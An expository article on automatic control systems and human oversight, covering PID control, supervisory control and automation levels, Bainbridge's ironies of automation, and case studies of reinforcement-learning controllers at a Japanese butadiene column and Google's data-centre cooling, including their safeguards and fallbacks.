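# Self-regulating control systems and the changing role of human oversight

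## How automatic controllers work and what they leave to people

A self-regulating control system measures some quantity, compares it with a target and acts to close the gap, without waiting for a person. A household thermostat does this with temperature. Aircraft autopilots, automated insulin pumps and the thousands of controllers in an oil refinery work on the same principle. For most of the history of these systems, engineers could write the rule for correcting the gap on one line. Some newer systems use machine learning to choose the corrections. In nearly all of them, people still choose the targets, watch the equipment and take over when it fails. Engineering psychologists have long asked whether people can do this remaining work well, and regulators now write rules that depend on the answer.

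### The closed loop

In a closed loop, a controller acts on a process and uses the measured result to decide its next action. The target value is called the setpoint. The usual first example is the centrifugal governor, which James Watt adapted in the 1700s to hold a steam engine at a steady speed. *Intuitive Analog Circuit Design* describes how two metal balls rotate with the engine and fly outward as it speeds up. Their movement partly closes the steam valve, so the engine slows, the balls drop and the valve opens again. Millers had similar devices earlier. Bissell's history of automatic control describes mechanisms that sensed a mill's speed and pressed the millstones back together, because stones that drift apart at high speed grind poor flour.

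The modern descendant of the governor is PID control, short for proportional-integral-derivative:

$$u(t) = k_p\,e(t) + k_i\int_0^t e(\tau)\,d\tau + k_d\,\frac{de(t)}{dt}$$

Here $u$ is the controller's output, such as a valve position, and $e$ is the error, the setpoint minus the measurement. The proportional term responds to the present error, the integral term to the error accumulated over time, and the derivative term to the error's rate of change, which forecasts the error by extending its current trend in a straight line. An engineer sets the gains $k_p$, $k_i$ and $k_d$ to suit the process. *Feedback Systems* (Åström and Murray, 2020) cites a 2002 survey of more than 11,000 controllers in refining, chemicals and paper, in which 97% of the regulatory controllers used this rule. Many leave out the derivative term because it amplifies measurement noise.

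### A tank with too much water

Take a tank with a floor area of 10 square metres, where inflow matches outflow and the level sits at the setpoint. An extra 0.5 cubic metres a minute starts to flow in. A purely proportional controller opens the outlet by 1 cubic metre a minute for every metre that the level stands too high. Write $h$ for that excess height in metres. (The sign of the error flips here, since the outlet has to open when the level is high.) The extra water in the tank is $10h$, and it changes at the rate of extra inflow minus extra outflow:

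$$10\,\frac{dh}{dt} = 0.5 - h, \qquad h(t) = 0.5\left(1 - e^{-t/10}\right)$$

The time constant is 10 minutes, which is how long the level takes to cover about 63% of its eventual rise. The level is 0.32 metres too high after 10 minutes and 0.43 metres too high after 20. It settles at 0.5 metres too high and stays there for as long as the extra water keeps coming. The error persists because the valve lets out extra water only when the level is too high, and it takes an error of 0.5 metres to let out the extra 0.5 cubic metres a minute.

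Raising the gain helps up to a point. Doubling it halves both the offset and the time constant, but the offset never reaches zero. Real valves and sensors also respond late, which makes a controller with high gain overshoot. In a process that Åström and Murray simulate, raising the gain from 1 to 5 cuts the offset from 50% to 17% of the requested change, but a gain of 8 makes the loop unstable.

People used to remove the offset by hand. Bernhardsson and Åström, in *Control System Design*, describe a constant called the reset, which early controllers added to their output and which someone adjusted until the error disappeared. The integral term does this job automatically. In the tank it opens the outlet further, in proportion to the accumulated excess:

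$$10\,\frac{dh}{dt} = 0.5 - h - k_i\int_0^t h(\tau)\,d\tau$$

*PID Control*, a textbook chapter, proves by contradiction that the level can come to rest only at the setpoint, $h = 0$. If it came to rest at any other height, the integral would keep growing and the valve would keep opening, so the level would not be at rest. With $k_i = 0.025$, for example, the level peaks about 0.37 metres above the setpoint after 20 minutes, then drains to within 4 centimetres of it by minute 100. The accumulated error approaches 20 metre-minutes, which multiplied by 0.025 gives 0.5, exactly the extra outflow the tank needs.

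The proof assumes that the loop settles, which too large an integral gain can prevent. It also assumes that the valve can still move. Once the valve is fully open, the integral keeps accumulating, and the controller may hold the valve open long after the level has recovered. Engineers call this windup. Practical controllers include a correction for it, along with a manual switch that lets an operator set the valve directly. Manual control is the simplest kind of fallback, the term for whatever takes over when the main controller is off or has failed.

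### The layers of a plant

A large plant runs its loops through a distributed control system (DCS), made up of computers that control the process and screens that display it to the operators. The PID loops form the bottom layer and connect directly to sensors and valves.

Many plants put model predictive control (MPC) above their PID loops. At each step, an MPC program takes the latest measurements, uses a model to forecast the results of various sequences of moves, and picks the best sequence within set limits. It carries out only the first move, then repeats the calculation with fresh measurements. A PID controller on the tank reacts once the level has risen, but an MPC program with a forecast of the extra inflow can lower the level beforehand. It can also take the next vessel downstream into account. The MPC program usually sends its output to the PID loops as new setpoints. Åström and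 Murray note that advanced control has not made PID less important, because the upper layer performs only as well as the loops beneath it.

In the next layer, an alarm sounds when a measurement crosses a threshold, and an operator works out why, then changes a setpoint, takes a loop into manual or shuts something down. The layers below can make this harder because, as Bainbridge (1983) pointed out in *Ironies of Automation*, automatic control can camouflage a failure by compensating for it. If the tank springs a slow leak, the controller closes the outlet a little further each hour and the level on the screen stays at its setpoint. The level starts to fall only when the outlet is fully shut, so an operator who watches just the level doesn't learn of the leak until then, though the valve position had shown it all along.

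The last layer is the interlock, an automatic rule that blocks or stops an action when a dangerous condition appears, independently of the normal controller and the operator. A switch near the rim of the tank might close the inlet whatever the level controller commands. In hazardous plants, engineers build the critical interlocks into a separate safety system with its own sensors and logic, so that one fault does not disable both control and protection. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) gives the example of a nuclear power plant, where electronic circuits respond to an extreme abnormality by triggering the insertion of neutron-absorbing rods and the injection of high-pressure coolant. The operators take the follow-up actions and manage less threatening failures entirely by themselves.

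This division of labour depends largely on how much time there is to respond. If a process can drift safely for several minutes, a person has time to think. Bainbridge held that failures that develop within seconds require a reliable automatic response, and that nobody should build the process if no such response exists and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

### Where a learning controller fits

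In reinforcement learning (RL), a program learns through training which actions earn the most reward over time. Training produces a policy, a function that takes the measured state of the process and returns an action. MPC has much the same aim, to minimize total cost over a stretch of time, but it uses an explicit model to search for the best actions at every step. An RL program searches during training, by trying actions, often on a simulator, and adjusting the policy based on the results.

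*A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) describes uses of RL at almost every layer of normal control. At the lowest layer, RL can tune the gains of a PID controller or move the valves directly. Higher up, it can choose setpoints in response to prices and demand. In one design, an RL program sets an economic schedule and an MPC program beneath it carries out the schedule while enforcing the constraints. The choice of layer affects safety. A program that only chooses setpoints leaves the PID loops beneath it in place, and engineers can limit the actions it takes or the states it lets the process reach. A program that moves valves directly has less control beneath it to limit the effects of a bad choice.

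RL is attractive where the model is poor. In work on bioprocesses that Bloor and colleagues review, a policy that first trained on an approximate model and then adapted to the true process outperformed a nonlinear MPC program, because it handled uncertainty and model errors better. But process engineers take for granted a guarantee of stability and the zero lasting error that the integral term gave the tank, and standard RL provides neither by itself. Its usual treatment of constraints also keeps the process within limits only on average, so a tank could still overflow at times. Bloor and colleagues judge this insufficient for most engineering systems. Many researchers therefore combine RL with PID or MPC instead of replacing them.

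### Supervisory control and its levels

Once computers close the control loops, people move from steering to supervising. They set targets, watch the automatic system and step in when it fails, a role the engineer Thomas Sheridan and others named supervisory control. Sheridan and Hennessy describe it as a cycle of five activities, in which the supervisor plans what the system should do, instructs the computer, monitors the result, intervenes when necessary and learns from the experience. Small adjustments happen at short intervals within the monitoring step, while learning improves planning over much longer ones.

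In the strict form of supervisory control, the computer closes a control loop itself, acting on new measurements with only general authorisation. In a looser sense, the term also covers computers that process information for display or turn a broad command into detailed actions without checking the result. The two can look alike from the control room because the supervisor sees and acts through the computer in both cases. A supervisor who mistakes a computer executing a fixed sequence for one that corrects for disturbances will expect protection that does not exist.

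How much authority the computer has is a matter of degree. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of remotely operated underwater vehicles, proposed a scale of ten levels that later writers have reused and reworded many times:

| Level | What the computer does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing until the person hands over a decided task | Makes every decision |
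| 2–4 | Lists options, then recommends one, then selects one | Decides whether to act on it |
| 5 | Selects an action and carries it out on approval | Approves or refuses |
| 6 | Selects an action and carries it out after a delay | May stop it in time |
| 7–9 | Acts, then reports always, on request, or when its program calls for it | Learns of the action afterwards, if at all |
| 10 | Determines whether to act at all, and whether to report | Has no part in the decision |

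A single number is a crude measure of automation, because a system can be highly automatic in one respect and not in another. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) therefore separated four functions, also listed in a MITRE review of aviation automation: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying the action out. Each can have its own level of automation. An alarm system automates the acquisition and some of the analysis and leaves the rest to the operator. A system in advisory mode also automates much of the selection by recommending actions, but a person carries them out.

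At level 5, an action waits for a person's approval, whereas at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person vetoes it. According to MITRE, Endsley and Kiris made the same distinction in 1995 between a mode in which the human must concur and one in which the human can only veto. Requiring approval puts a human judgement before every action, but it is slow. An operator could approve one valve movement every few minutes on the tank, but not the movements of a thousand loops. A veto scales far better, but it works only if the person notices the problem, understands it and still has time to act. A person who has approved five hundred sensible recommendations may also approve the next one without reading it, which makes level 5 effectively the same as level 6.

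Researchers dispute how well these scales predict what operators do. Jamieson and Skraaning, who work on human factors in complex plants, agree with a critic of the scales that such models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. They also agree that researchers should turn from constrained artificial tasks to real operating environments. The scales describe who has authority over what, but performance also depends on factors such as training, workload and screen design.

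In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor a system and intervene to reduce its risks. They argue that to intervene, people need enough understanding to recognise a problem and enough control to act on it. They also distinguish real-time oversight, where someone corrects or halts a single output, from systemic oversight, where someone studies results over weeks and retrains or redesigns the system. A tank operator who switches a loop to manual is exercising real-time oversight, while an engineer who notices from a month of records that the outlet has been gradually closing is exercising systemic oversight and may have a better chance of finding the leak.

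### Bainbridge's argument

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London who studied process operators, wrote the classic five-page account of what can go wrong with supervisory control. Bainbridge argued that a designer who regards operators as unreliable will automate whatever can be automated. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, an arbitrary collection for which nobody may have provided much support. Typically, the operator has to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

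Taking over from an automatic controller requires manual skill, which fades without use. Experienced operators move a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while inexperienced ones make it swing around the target. An operator who has spent years watching a screen may have become inexperienced again. They have to wait to see what each action does, and cannot easily tell whether an odd response comes from a fault or from their own clumsy correction. People also take over when something is already wrong, when the process needs unusual actions and a more skilled operator than average.

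Diagnosis suffers in the same way. Operators learn how a process behaves by controlling it and seeing the results, and Bainbridge doubted that classroom teaching could substitute for this. The supervisors of automated plants in 1983 were former manual operators, and they relied on skills that the next generation would have no chance to acquire. Supervisors also need to know the current state of the process. Some manual operators came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but a supervisor who has to act on a sudden alarm has had no time to do this.

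Monitoring is also difficult. Citing vigilance experiments from around 1950, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Plants therefore need automatic alarms, but this raises the question of who will notice when the alarms stop working. Requiring operators to keep a log does not ensure that they pay attention, because people can write numbers down without taking them in. Bainbridge wrote that the monitor "has been given an impossible task" when a plant uses a computer because it can weigh more factors, faster, than a person can. No person can check such a computer's decisions as it makes them, so the supervisor can judge only whether the results look acceptable.

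Automation takes over the easy parts of an operator's job, leaves the rare hard ones, and removes the daily practice that made people able to do them. Better automation makes practice rarer, so Bainbridge concluded that the most successful systems may need the greatest investment in training. She recommended that operators control the system by hand for a short period in every shift or, failing that, practice on a simulator. She also recommended training them in general strategies, because nobody can rehearse an unforeseen fault. For the systems themselves, she recommended automatic shutdown wherever shutdown is simple and cheap, and automation that fails obviously rather than gradually.

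The paper relies mostly on reasoning, supported by small studies and observations from plants. It does not measure how large these effects are, but later experiments did. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, for example, thirty people ran a simulated task. Automating the task's execution helped them in normal operation but hurt their recovery after a failure.

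### The reply from human error

The argument does not show that an automated plant is more dangerous than a manual one. People who control a process by hand misread gauges, open the wrong valve and lose concentration during night shifts. Automation removes many of these errors, though it also removes operators' practice at manual control. Bainbridge accepted that computers make fully specified decisions faster and more accurately than operators do, and she discussed interlocks as a remedy for operators' mistakes.

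The disagreement is about whether automation reduces total harm. In an invented example, a process has one emergency a year under either manual or automatic control. Under manual control, the operators make ten harmful routine errors a year and mishandle only one emergency in ten because they are in practice. Automation eliminates the routine errors, but the operators fall out of practice and mishandle one emergency in two. Automation still reduces total harm unless a mishandled emergency does more than 25 times as much harm as a routine error. The difference could easily be that large if a routine error spoils a batch and a mishandled emergency bursts a vessel.

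Automation shifts some human error instead of eliminating it. Operators make mistakes in setting up and monitoring automatic equipment, particularly when it gives them little feedback, and designers make mistakes that go unnoticed until something unusual happens. Bainbridge complained that people who had collected figures on designers' errors were reluctant to publish them because the figures were hard to interpret. The benefit of automation also varies with the operator's workload. In experiments by Ephrath and Young that she cites, people controlled a single loop better by hand, but performed better with an autopilot in a busy cockpit simulator.

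## An AI controller on a distillation column in Japan

At a synthetic rubber plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, operators used to adjust two valves on a distillation column about every 15 minutes, day and night. Since 2022, a reinforcement-learning program has set those valves instead. The plant belongs to ENEOS Materials, which was the rubber business of the chemical company JSR until April 2022. Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of control systems, supplied the program. When it announced the first results, Yokogawa (2022) said, based on its own market survey, that this was the first AI in the world to control a chemical plant's valves directly. Nearly all the evidence comes from the two companies, much of it through trade magazines.

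### Two valves and three aims

The column purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. Heat boils a liquid mixture, and the substances that evaporate more easily rise through the column while the rest collect lower down. Butadiene boils at nearly the same temperature as some of the hydrocarbons mixed with it, so the separation is delicate, and swings in the liquid level can spoil the product. Yokogawa vice president Kenji Hasegawa explained in Chemical Processing's *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence* that the heat comes from boiler steam, which requires fuel, and from other processes at the plant, whose waste heat costs little but varies.

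The operators had to keep the liquid level steady, keep the product within specification and use as much waste heat as possible, but these aims conflict. Using more waste heat saves steam, but a sudden change in its supply alters the rate of boiling and moves the level. Relying on boiler steam keeps the level steadier but uses more fuel. Rain also disturbs the level by cooling the column.

A PID loop is a poor fit for this problem. It ties one valve to one measurement and drives a single error to zero, but here both valves affected the level, and "as much waste heat as possible" is not a setpoint. MPC, which Yokogawa calls advanced process control, can balance several aims at once, but it needs a good model. Yokogawa says it performs poorly with rapid vaporisation and large changes in the raw material. The plant's staff told Yokogawa in *"A world's first" is now routine* that they had tried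 and failed to automate the valves with the DCS and with MPC. The interview gives no detail of those attempts, so a better MPC design might have worked.

Yoshiro Sakura, a production technology manager at ENEOS Materials, gave the fullest account of the project at a Yokogawa conference. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, which Yokogawa sponsored, reported his talk. Much of the butadiene process already ran automatically, and the engineers did not change that part. Sakura's team looked for a process that still needed frequent manual adjustment, had useful data and offered a real gain in stability, quality or energy use, and found one column that qualified.

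### How the program learns

The learning method is Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP), which Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology developed in 2018. It extends KDPP, an earlier method the institute had devised for robots with many joints. Takami, Asahizawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Applying Reinforcement Learning to Real Equipment System for Process Control*, tested KDPP on a training rig with three water tanks.

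Water on the rig runs from the top tank through the middle one to the bottom one. The program controls the valve that feeds the top tank, and it has to keep the bottom tank 30% full. Each valve movement takes a while to reach the bottom tank, which makes the job hard to do by hand. The state consists of six measurements: three levels, two flows and the valve's position. Every two seconds the program picks one of five actions, which change the valve opening by −3, −1, 0, +1 or +3 percentage points. The reward depends on the bottom tank's level $L$, in percent:

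$$R = 0.1\,(30 - |L - 30|)$$

The program earns 3 at the target and loses 0.1 for each percentage point of deviation in either direction. Since the total over time is what counts, an action that costs a little now can be worthwhile if it leads to a better state. Dynamic policy programming, the core of the method, defines the value $V$ of a state $s$ like this:

$$V(s)=\max_{\pi}\sum_{a}\pi(a\mid s)\left[\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\big(r+\gamma V(s')\big)-\frac{1}{\eta}\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\bar\pi(a\mid s)}\right]$$

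Here $\pi(a\mid s)$ is the probability that the policy picks action $a$ in state $s$, $T$ is the probability that the process then moves to state $s'$, $r$ is the reward for that step, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. Without the last term, this is the standard definition of the best value a policy can achieve. The last term penalizes moving far from the current policy $\bar\pi$, and a larger $\eta$ weakens the penalty. When data are scarce, one lucky result can make a bad action look good, and the penalty keeps that result from changing the policy drastically.

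The kernel in this method is a function that measures how similar two states are. The program uses it to estimate the value of a state it has never visited from similar states that it has. With each of the six measurements divided into ten bands, a plain table would have a million states, and the program would have to visit each one to learn anything about it.

The factorial part, which KDPP lacked, reduces the number of actions the program must assess. With five moves per valve, two valves allow 25 combinations and ten valves allow almost 9.8 million. A factorial method splits the choice by valve, so it assesses only 50 moves for ten valves. Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2020) combined this splitting with a faster approximation of the kernel in *Scalable reinforcement learning for plant-wide control of vinyl acetate monomer process*, and tested the result on a commercial simulator of a whole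 chemical plant. Without a model of the process, the program learned a stable policy that increased output and performed comparably to a state-of-the-art model-based controller. On a column with two valves, the splitting matters much less than the cautious updates and the kernel.

Training the program on the water tanks took Takami and colleagues about four hours, over 30 trials of 200 steps each, or 6,000 valve decisions. The program then brought an empty tank to a stable level in 82 seconds, compared with 208 seconds for a PID controller. This comparison somewhat favors the program, because the researchers tuned the PID controller with a 1942 method that tends to produce overshoot. The program also settled at an average of 31.4% instead of the 30% target, while the PID controller averaged 29.96%. The reward formula alone did not remove this lasting error, as an integral term does. When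 the program took one reading per step instead of four, it never settled, probably because a single reading does not show how fast the levels are changing.

Hasegawa gives a figure of about 30 trials for the distillation column too, all on a simulator, but this leaves out the human work. Zhu, Takami and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Alleviating parameter-tuning burden in reinforcement learning for large-scale process control* that people who set up such a program spend much of their time adjusting its parameters by trial and error. Somebody also has to write the reward. If the reward for a column lost one point for each percentage point of level error and two points for each tonne of steam, the program would let the level drift by up to two percentage points to save a tonne. If an engineer doubled the penalty on level error, the program would allow a drift of only one. Takamitsu Matsubara,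 the professor who led the work at Nara, called reward design the key to reinforcement learning. Yokogawa warns customers on the page for its *AI Control Learning Service* that learning does not guarantee the best control model.

### From the simulator to the valves

The project began in August 2020. Yokogawa built a simulator of the column from the plant's design information and operating data, and trained FKDPP on it. Mistakes during training could not harm the plant, but FKDPP could learn only about situations that the simulator reproduced.

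Engineers then checked the program against records of past operation to see whether it would have kept the column stable and how it would have responded to problems. They repeated the check with live data and asked veteran operators whether they were satisfied with its instructions. If the team could not explain the program's behaviour, or could not see a clear energy benefit, they trained the program again.

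For the next six months, the program ran in advisory mode. It recommended valve settings, and operators reviewed them and typed the ones they accepted into the DCS. At one round every 15 minutes, that is roughly 17,500 rounds. Sakura said this long period reduced the risk and helped operators understand and trust the program.

The engineers closed the loop only after that. The program now sent its settings to the valves through the DCS, within rule-based limits. The plant's alarms, interlocks and other safety layers stayed in place, and the companies planned in advance what to do if the AI system malfunctioned. Operators no longer approved each move, but they could switch the program off and return to ordinary DCS operation. This change moved the program from level 4 to about level 7 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

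### What the first 35 days and the next four years established

The program controlled the column for 840 hours, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. At the old pace, operators would have made about 3,360 rounds of adjustment. According to Sakura, nobody took over manually and the column made no off-specification product. The companies had decided beforehand that success required at least 30 days under the program's control. The run ended because the plant shut down for annual maintenance.

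A member of the production team recalled several phone calls from operators during the run "asking if it was OK to stop the AI", because it was doing things with the valves that they had not thought of. Operators had by then reviewed the program's recommendations for six months. An operator who phones a colleague before pressing the stop control probably does not feel free to press it, so the 840 hours without a takeover reflect decisions to let the program continue as well as the quality of its control.

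Because the run in January and February covered only one season, the companies restarted the program after the shutdown and kept it running for almost a year, through outdoor temperatures that varied by about 40°C and daily changes in the raw material. Yokogawa (2023) announced in March 2023 that ENEOS Materials had formally adopted it. By the time Sakura spoke in 2026, the program had been in routine use for more than four years, and the plant had attributed no problems to the model. It keeps the column's level within 5% of the target, and the production team wants to narrow that to about 2%.

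Yokogawa has given conflicting accounts of what happened at the restart. In its 2023 announcement, the company said that the same model could stay in use after engineers modified the plant during the shutdown, and presented this as a sign of robustness. In its later interview with the plant's staff, it wrote that a new, more stable version went into use in April 2022. If the second account is right, the operators spent six months getting to know a different version from the one that went on to run the column.

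The best-known result is a 40% reduction in steam. A footnote to the 2023 announcement defines the baseline as the steam the plant used to maintain the liquid level under manual control. The reduction therefore doesn't apply to the whole plant, or necessarily to the whole column. If holding the level took half of the column's steam, for instance, a 40% cut would reduce the column's total by 20%. The figure also compares the program with people who adjusted two valves every 15 minutes, not with another automatic controller. Any controller that acted more often could let the level run closer to its limits and replace some steam with waste heat. The saving shows that automating these valves was worthwhile, but not how much of the benefit came from reinforcement learning.

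### Which tasks went, stayed and appeared

Operators no longer make about 35,000 rounds of routine valve adjustments a year, or weigh the weather, the waste heat and the level to choose each setting. The production team reports a lighter workload.

Operators still watch the column and respond to its alarms. People also still diagnose abnormal situations, the kind of work Honeywell's control-room agents address. They decide whether to switch the program off, and they run the column afterwards if they do.

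Engineers now have to choose the program's rewards and limits, judge new versions of it and plan for its failure. Operators had to assess its recommendations during the advisory period, and some now study its moves to learn from them. A member of the team said that the program sometimes operates the valves in ways people would never think of, partly because, unlike a person, it can move both at once. Such moves are useful for improving the process, but awkward for an operator, who has to decide whether a strange move is clever or faulty and can judge only by the results, as Bainbridge predicted.

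The fallback is the weakest part of the arrangement. The production team was not worried about the trial because it could "simply stop the AI and go back to normal DCS operation." On most of the plant, PID loops would then control the process. In normal DCS operation, however, an operator adjusted these two valves by hand. Every experienced operator had done so thousands of times by early 2022, but someone who joined the shift in 2024 may have hardly done it at all. Masataka Masutani, who headed production technology at the company, said the retirement of experienced staff was one of the pressures behind the project, so the people with the skill are also leaving. A simulator of the column already exists and would suit the regular practice that Bainbridge recommended, but neither Sakura's account nor the staff interview mentions such training.

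### Did the staged rollout justify the operators' trust?

The stages gave the operators good reasons to trust the program with routine work. Each stage exposed the plant to slightly more risk than the last, and the team could go back to training if it found a problem. Six months of advice also tested the program on the real column, where a simulator's errors would show up.

In advisory mode, however, the column responded only to the settings that operators accepted, so the trial could not show the effects of the ones they rejected. Control Global's report does not give the number rejected. A person also entered the settings one after the other, whereas the program later moved both valves together. The phone calls suggest that closed-loop operation still looked unfamiliar to the people on shift.

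A clean record also supports less confidence than it may seem to. Suppose that situations requiring a takeover occur at random, at an average rate of $\lambda$ per day. The chance of seeing none in 35 days is

$$P(0) = e^{-35\lambda}$$

The chance of seeing no takeovers in 35 days falls to 5% when the daily takeover rate $\lambda$ is about 3/35, or one every 12 days, so by the usual statistical standard the 35-day run ruled out only higher rates. Four years without a problem rules out rates higher than about one every 16 months, if the plant and the program did not change much during that time. This is good evidence that the controller can keep a level steady, but it is far too weak to rule out a failure that could injure someone, which a plant would want to be rarer than once in many centuries.

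Interlocks and limits have to protect against such failures, and Sakura's team designed the system on that basis. "The AI model was never the only safety barrier," Sakura said. The operators' trust is justified if they expect the program to handle the valves well and other equipment to intervene when it does not. But a member of the production team put the program's reliability at 100%, which no operating record could support. People who believe that figure have little reason to keep checking, and researchers call the resulting drop in attention automation complacency.

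### Fadhili and the standard product

In February 2023, Yokogawa began selling FKDPP for edge controllers, small industrial computers that sit close to the equipment they control (Yokogawa, 2023). In a demonstration on an experimental furnace, FKDPP stabilized the temperature in about 10 minutes, compared with about 30 for an automatically tuned PID controller. Matsubara attributed the commercial launch to the small number of learning trials FKDPP needs.

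In October 2025, Yokogawa announced a larger installation at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Several reinforcement-learning agents there jointly run the unit that strips acid gases, such as hydrogen sulphide, from natural gas. An amine solution absorbs the acid gases, and steam then heats the solution to drive them out so that the plant can reuse it. In Chemical Processing's *AI Technology Autonomously Optimizes Complex Chemical Processes* (2025), the Yokogawa consultant Karthik Gopalakrishnan described the agents as independent and complementary.

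Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026) reports that early measurements at Fadhili showed savings of 10 to 15% in amine and steam and about 5% in electricity, with a detailed evaluation still to come. AI agents wrote the article, and no person reviewed it before publication. These savings are not directly comparable with the larger 40% figure from Yokkaichi, which counts only the steam used to hold one column's level. Supervision is probably harder at Fadhili, where several agents act on one unit. An operator on the butadiene column who sees an odd valve movement knows which program made it and can switch that program off. At Fadhili, an odd temperature may result from several agents' combined actions, and switching off one agent changes the conditions for the others.

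Yokogawa made the technology a standard part of CENTUM, its main DCS, with version R7.02. It announced the release on 17 November 2026, in *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* ("CENTUM R7.02, with support for AI control and an AI estimation function, developed and released"), and put it on sale two days later. Le Fil IA describes both functions. AI control is a software block in the field controller, the computer that also runs the PID loops. It calculates valve settings from a model that FKDPP produced. AI estimation runs on a separate station and uses temperatures, pressures and flows to estimate quantities that are hard to measure directly, such as a concentration. It also displays how much each measurement contributed to the estimate.

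At Yokkaichi, engineers had to add the program and connect it to the DCS. In R7.02 it is a block in the controller, and operators follow it from their usual screens, as they would a PID loop. The familiar screens make the function easier to adopt, but they could lead operators to expect its moves to be as easy to explain as a PID loop's. When a PID loop opens a valve, an operator can usually work out why from the error on the screen. The program at Yokkaichi makes moves that experienced operators did not expect, and on the water tanks its predecessor settled slightly off target.

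Yokogawa has delivered more than 30,000 CENTUM systems since 1975, so a standard function could reach plants that have prepared far less than Yokkaichi had. The customer evaluates the model before putting it to work. ENEOS Materials did this over 18 months, meeting weekly with Yokogawa's engineers and using a column it had chosen because the method suited it. Gopalakrishnan expected other plants to need one to two years and said that some customers try to go faster. R7.02 removes much of the work of connecting the program to the plant. No part of the installation depends on the six months in which operators check the program's advice, so a customer in a hurry could still cut that period short.

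## AI control of cooling in data centres and large buildings

In 2016, operators at Google's data centres began to adjust the cooling on the advice of a program from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. By 2018 the program was sending its settings directly to the equipment. Advice also came before direct control at Yokkaichi, but Google's operators had asked for the change themselves. Cooling plants also have a better fallback than the butadiene column, because automatic rules already ran them before AI was introduced. DeepMind and Google later tested a related controller in two large buildings and published far more detail about it, including how hard it was to specify what the controller must not do.

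### From advice to direct control

Nearly all the electricity that servers use turns into heat, which pumps, chillers and cooling towers have to carry away. Evans and Gao (2016) wrote in *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* that good settings for this equipment are hard to find because the machines affect one another in nonlinear ways, the weather keeps changing, and no two sites have the same layout.

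The program learned from records that thousands of sensors had already collected. One group of neural networks predicted the site's power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is the energy the whole building uses divided by the energy its computers use. Two more groups predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, so the program could avoid recommendations that would take the site outside its operating limits.

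In a test on a live data centre, cooling energy fell by 40%. Evans and Gao equate this to a 15% cut in the site's overhead, the part of PUE above 1, which also includes electrical losses. Cooling must have made up about three eighths of that overhead. At a site with a PUE of 1.2, a 15% cut in overhead would lower PUE to 1.17 and total energy use by 2.5%. The published evidence is a graph of one typical test day with the recommendations switched on and off. In their post, Evans and Gao describe the saving both as "up to" 40% and as a consistent 40%. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that the claim drew criticism because nobody had peer-reviewed it and outsiders could not reproduce it.

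The operators learned from the AI's recommendations, for example, to spread the cooling load over more equipment instead of less. But Gamble and Gao (2018) reported in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, and that the operators wanted the same savings without the manual work. The direct controller takes in sensor readings and issues new settings every five minutes. The change from recommendations to direct control was a move from about level 4 to about level 7 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

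Under direct control, the sites initially used 12% less energy per unit of cooling than before AI control, and about 30% less after nine months. These figures are separate from the 40% result, which came from switching the program on and off at one site. Because they are comparisons with past performance, they also include the effects of anything else that changed, such as repairs or milder weather. Gamble and Gao attribute the improvement over the nine months to the growth in training data from roughly 12 million examples to more than 80 million.

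### Google's eight safeguards

Gamble and Gao list eight mechanisms that keep the controller within bounds:

1. Continuous monitoring for violations of the safety constraints.
2. An automatic switch to a neutral state if a violation occurs.
3. A smooth transfer during that switch, so that the equipment does not change abruptly.
4. Two-layer verification of each action before it takes effect.
5. Constant communication between the program, which runs in the cloud, and the plant.
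6. Uncertainty estimates, which remove actions the program has low confidence in.
7. Rules and heuristics that take over when AI control ends.
8. A human override that is always available and outranks the AI.

In two-layer verification, the cloud program first checks its chosen action against a list of constraints that the data centre's operators wrote. It then sends the action to the site, where the local control system checks it against a separate list. The second check can stop a command garbled by a software fault, and it still works if the first list contains a mistake. It gives less protection against an error that both layers share. For instance, if both rely on a thermometer that reads two degrees too low, both will allow an action that makes the room two degrees too warm.

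The program searches billions of possible actions for the one with the biggest predicted saving. Its networks will overestimate the savings from some actions, and the search tends to find those. The program uses the uncertainty estimates to remove actions for which the networks have little basis for a prediction, so it is less likely to choose an overestimated one.

When an operator turns off AI control, the on-site rules take over the plant. Most of the industry uses this kind of automation. Google's operators, unlike those at Yokkaichi, need no manual skill for an ordinary exit, but somebody has to update the rules as the equipment changes. Google also limited the controller to a narrower operating range than it could have used. This reduced the savings, and Google planned to widen the range as the technology matured.

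### How BCOOLER chooses its settings

Gamble and Gao's post explains the safeguards but not the algorithm. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) is the best source on the algorithm. It describes a controller called BCOOLER, which DeepMind and Google developed from the data centre work and tested with Trane, a supplier of cooling equipment and building controls. One test site was a university plant that cooled several campus buildings, and the other was a complex with a shopping centre, restaurants, apartments and a clinic.

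In such a plant, cold water circulates through the buildings and comes back warm. Chillers, which work like large refrigerators, move the heat into a second water loop, and cooling towers release it outdoors by evaporation. A fixed program called the Sequence of Operations normally determines which machines run and at what setpoints. BCOOLER took over most of this role, while the ordinary control loops beneath it still kept the machines at their setpoints.

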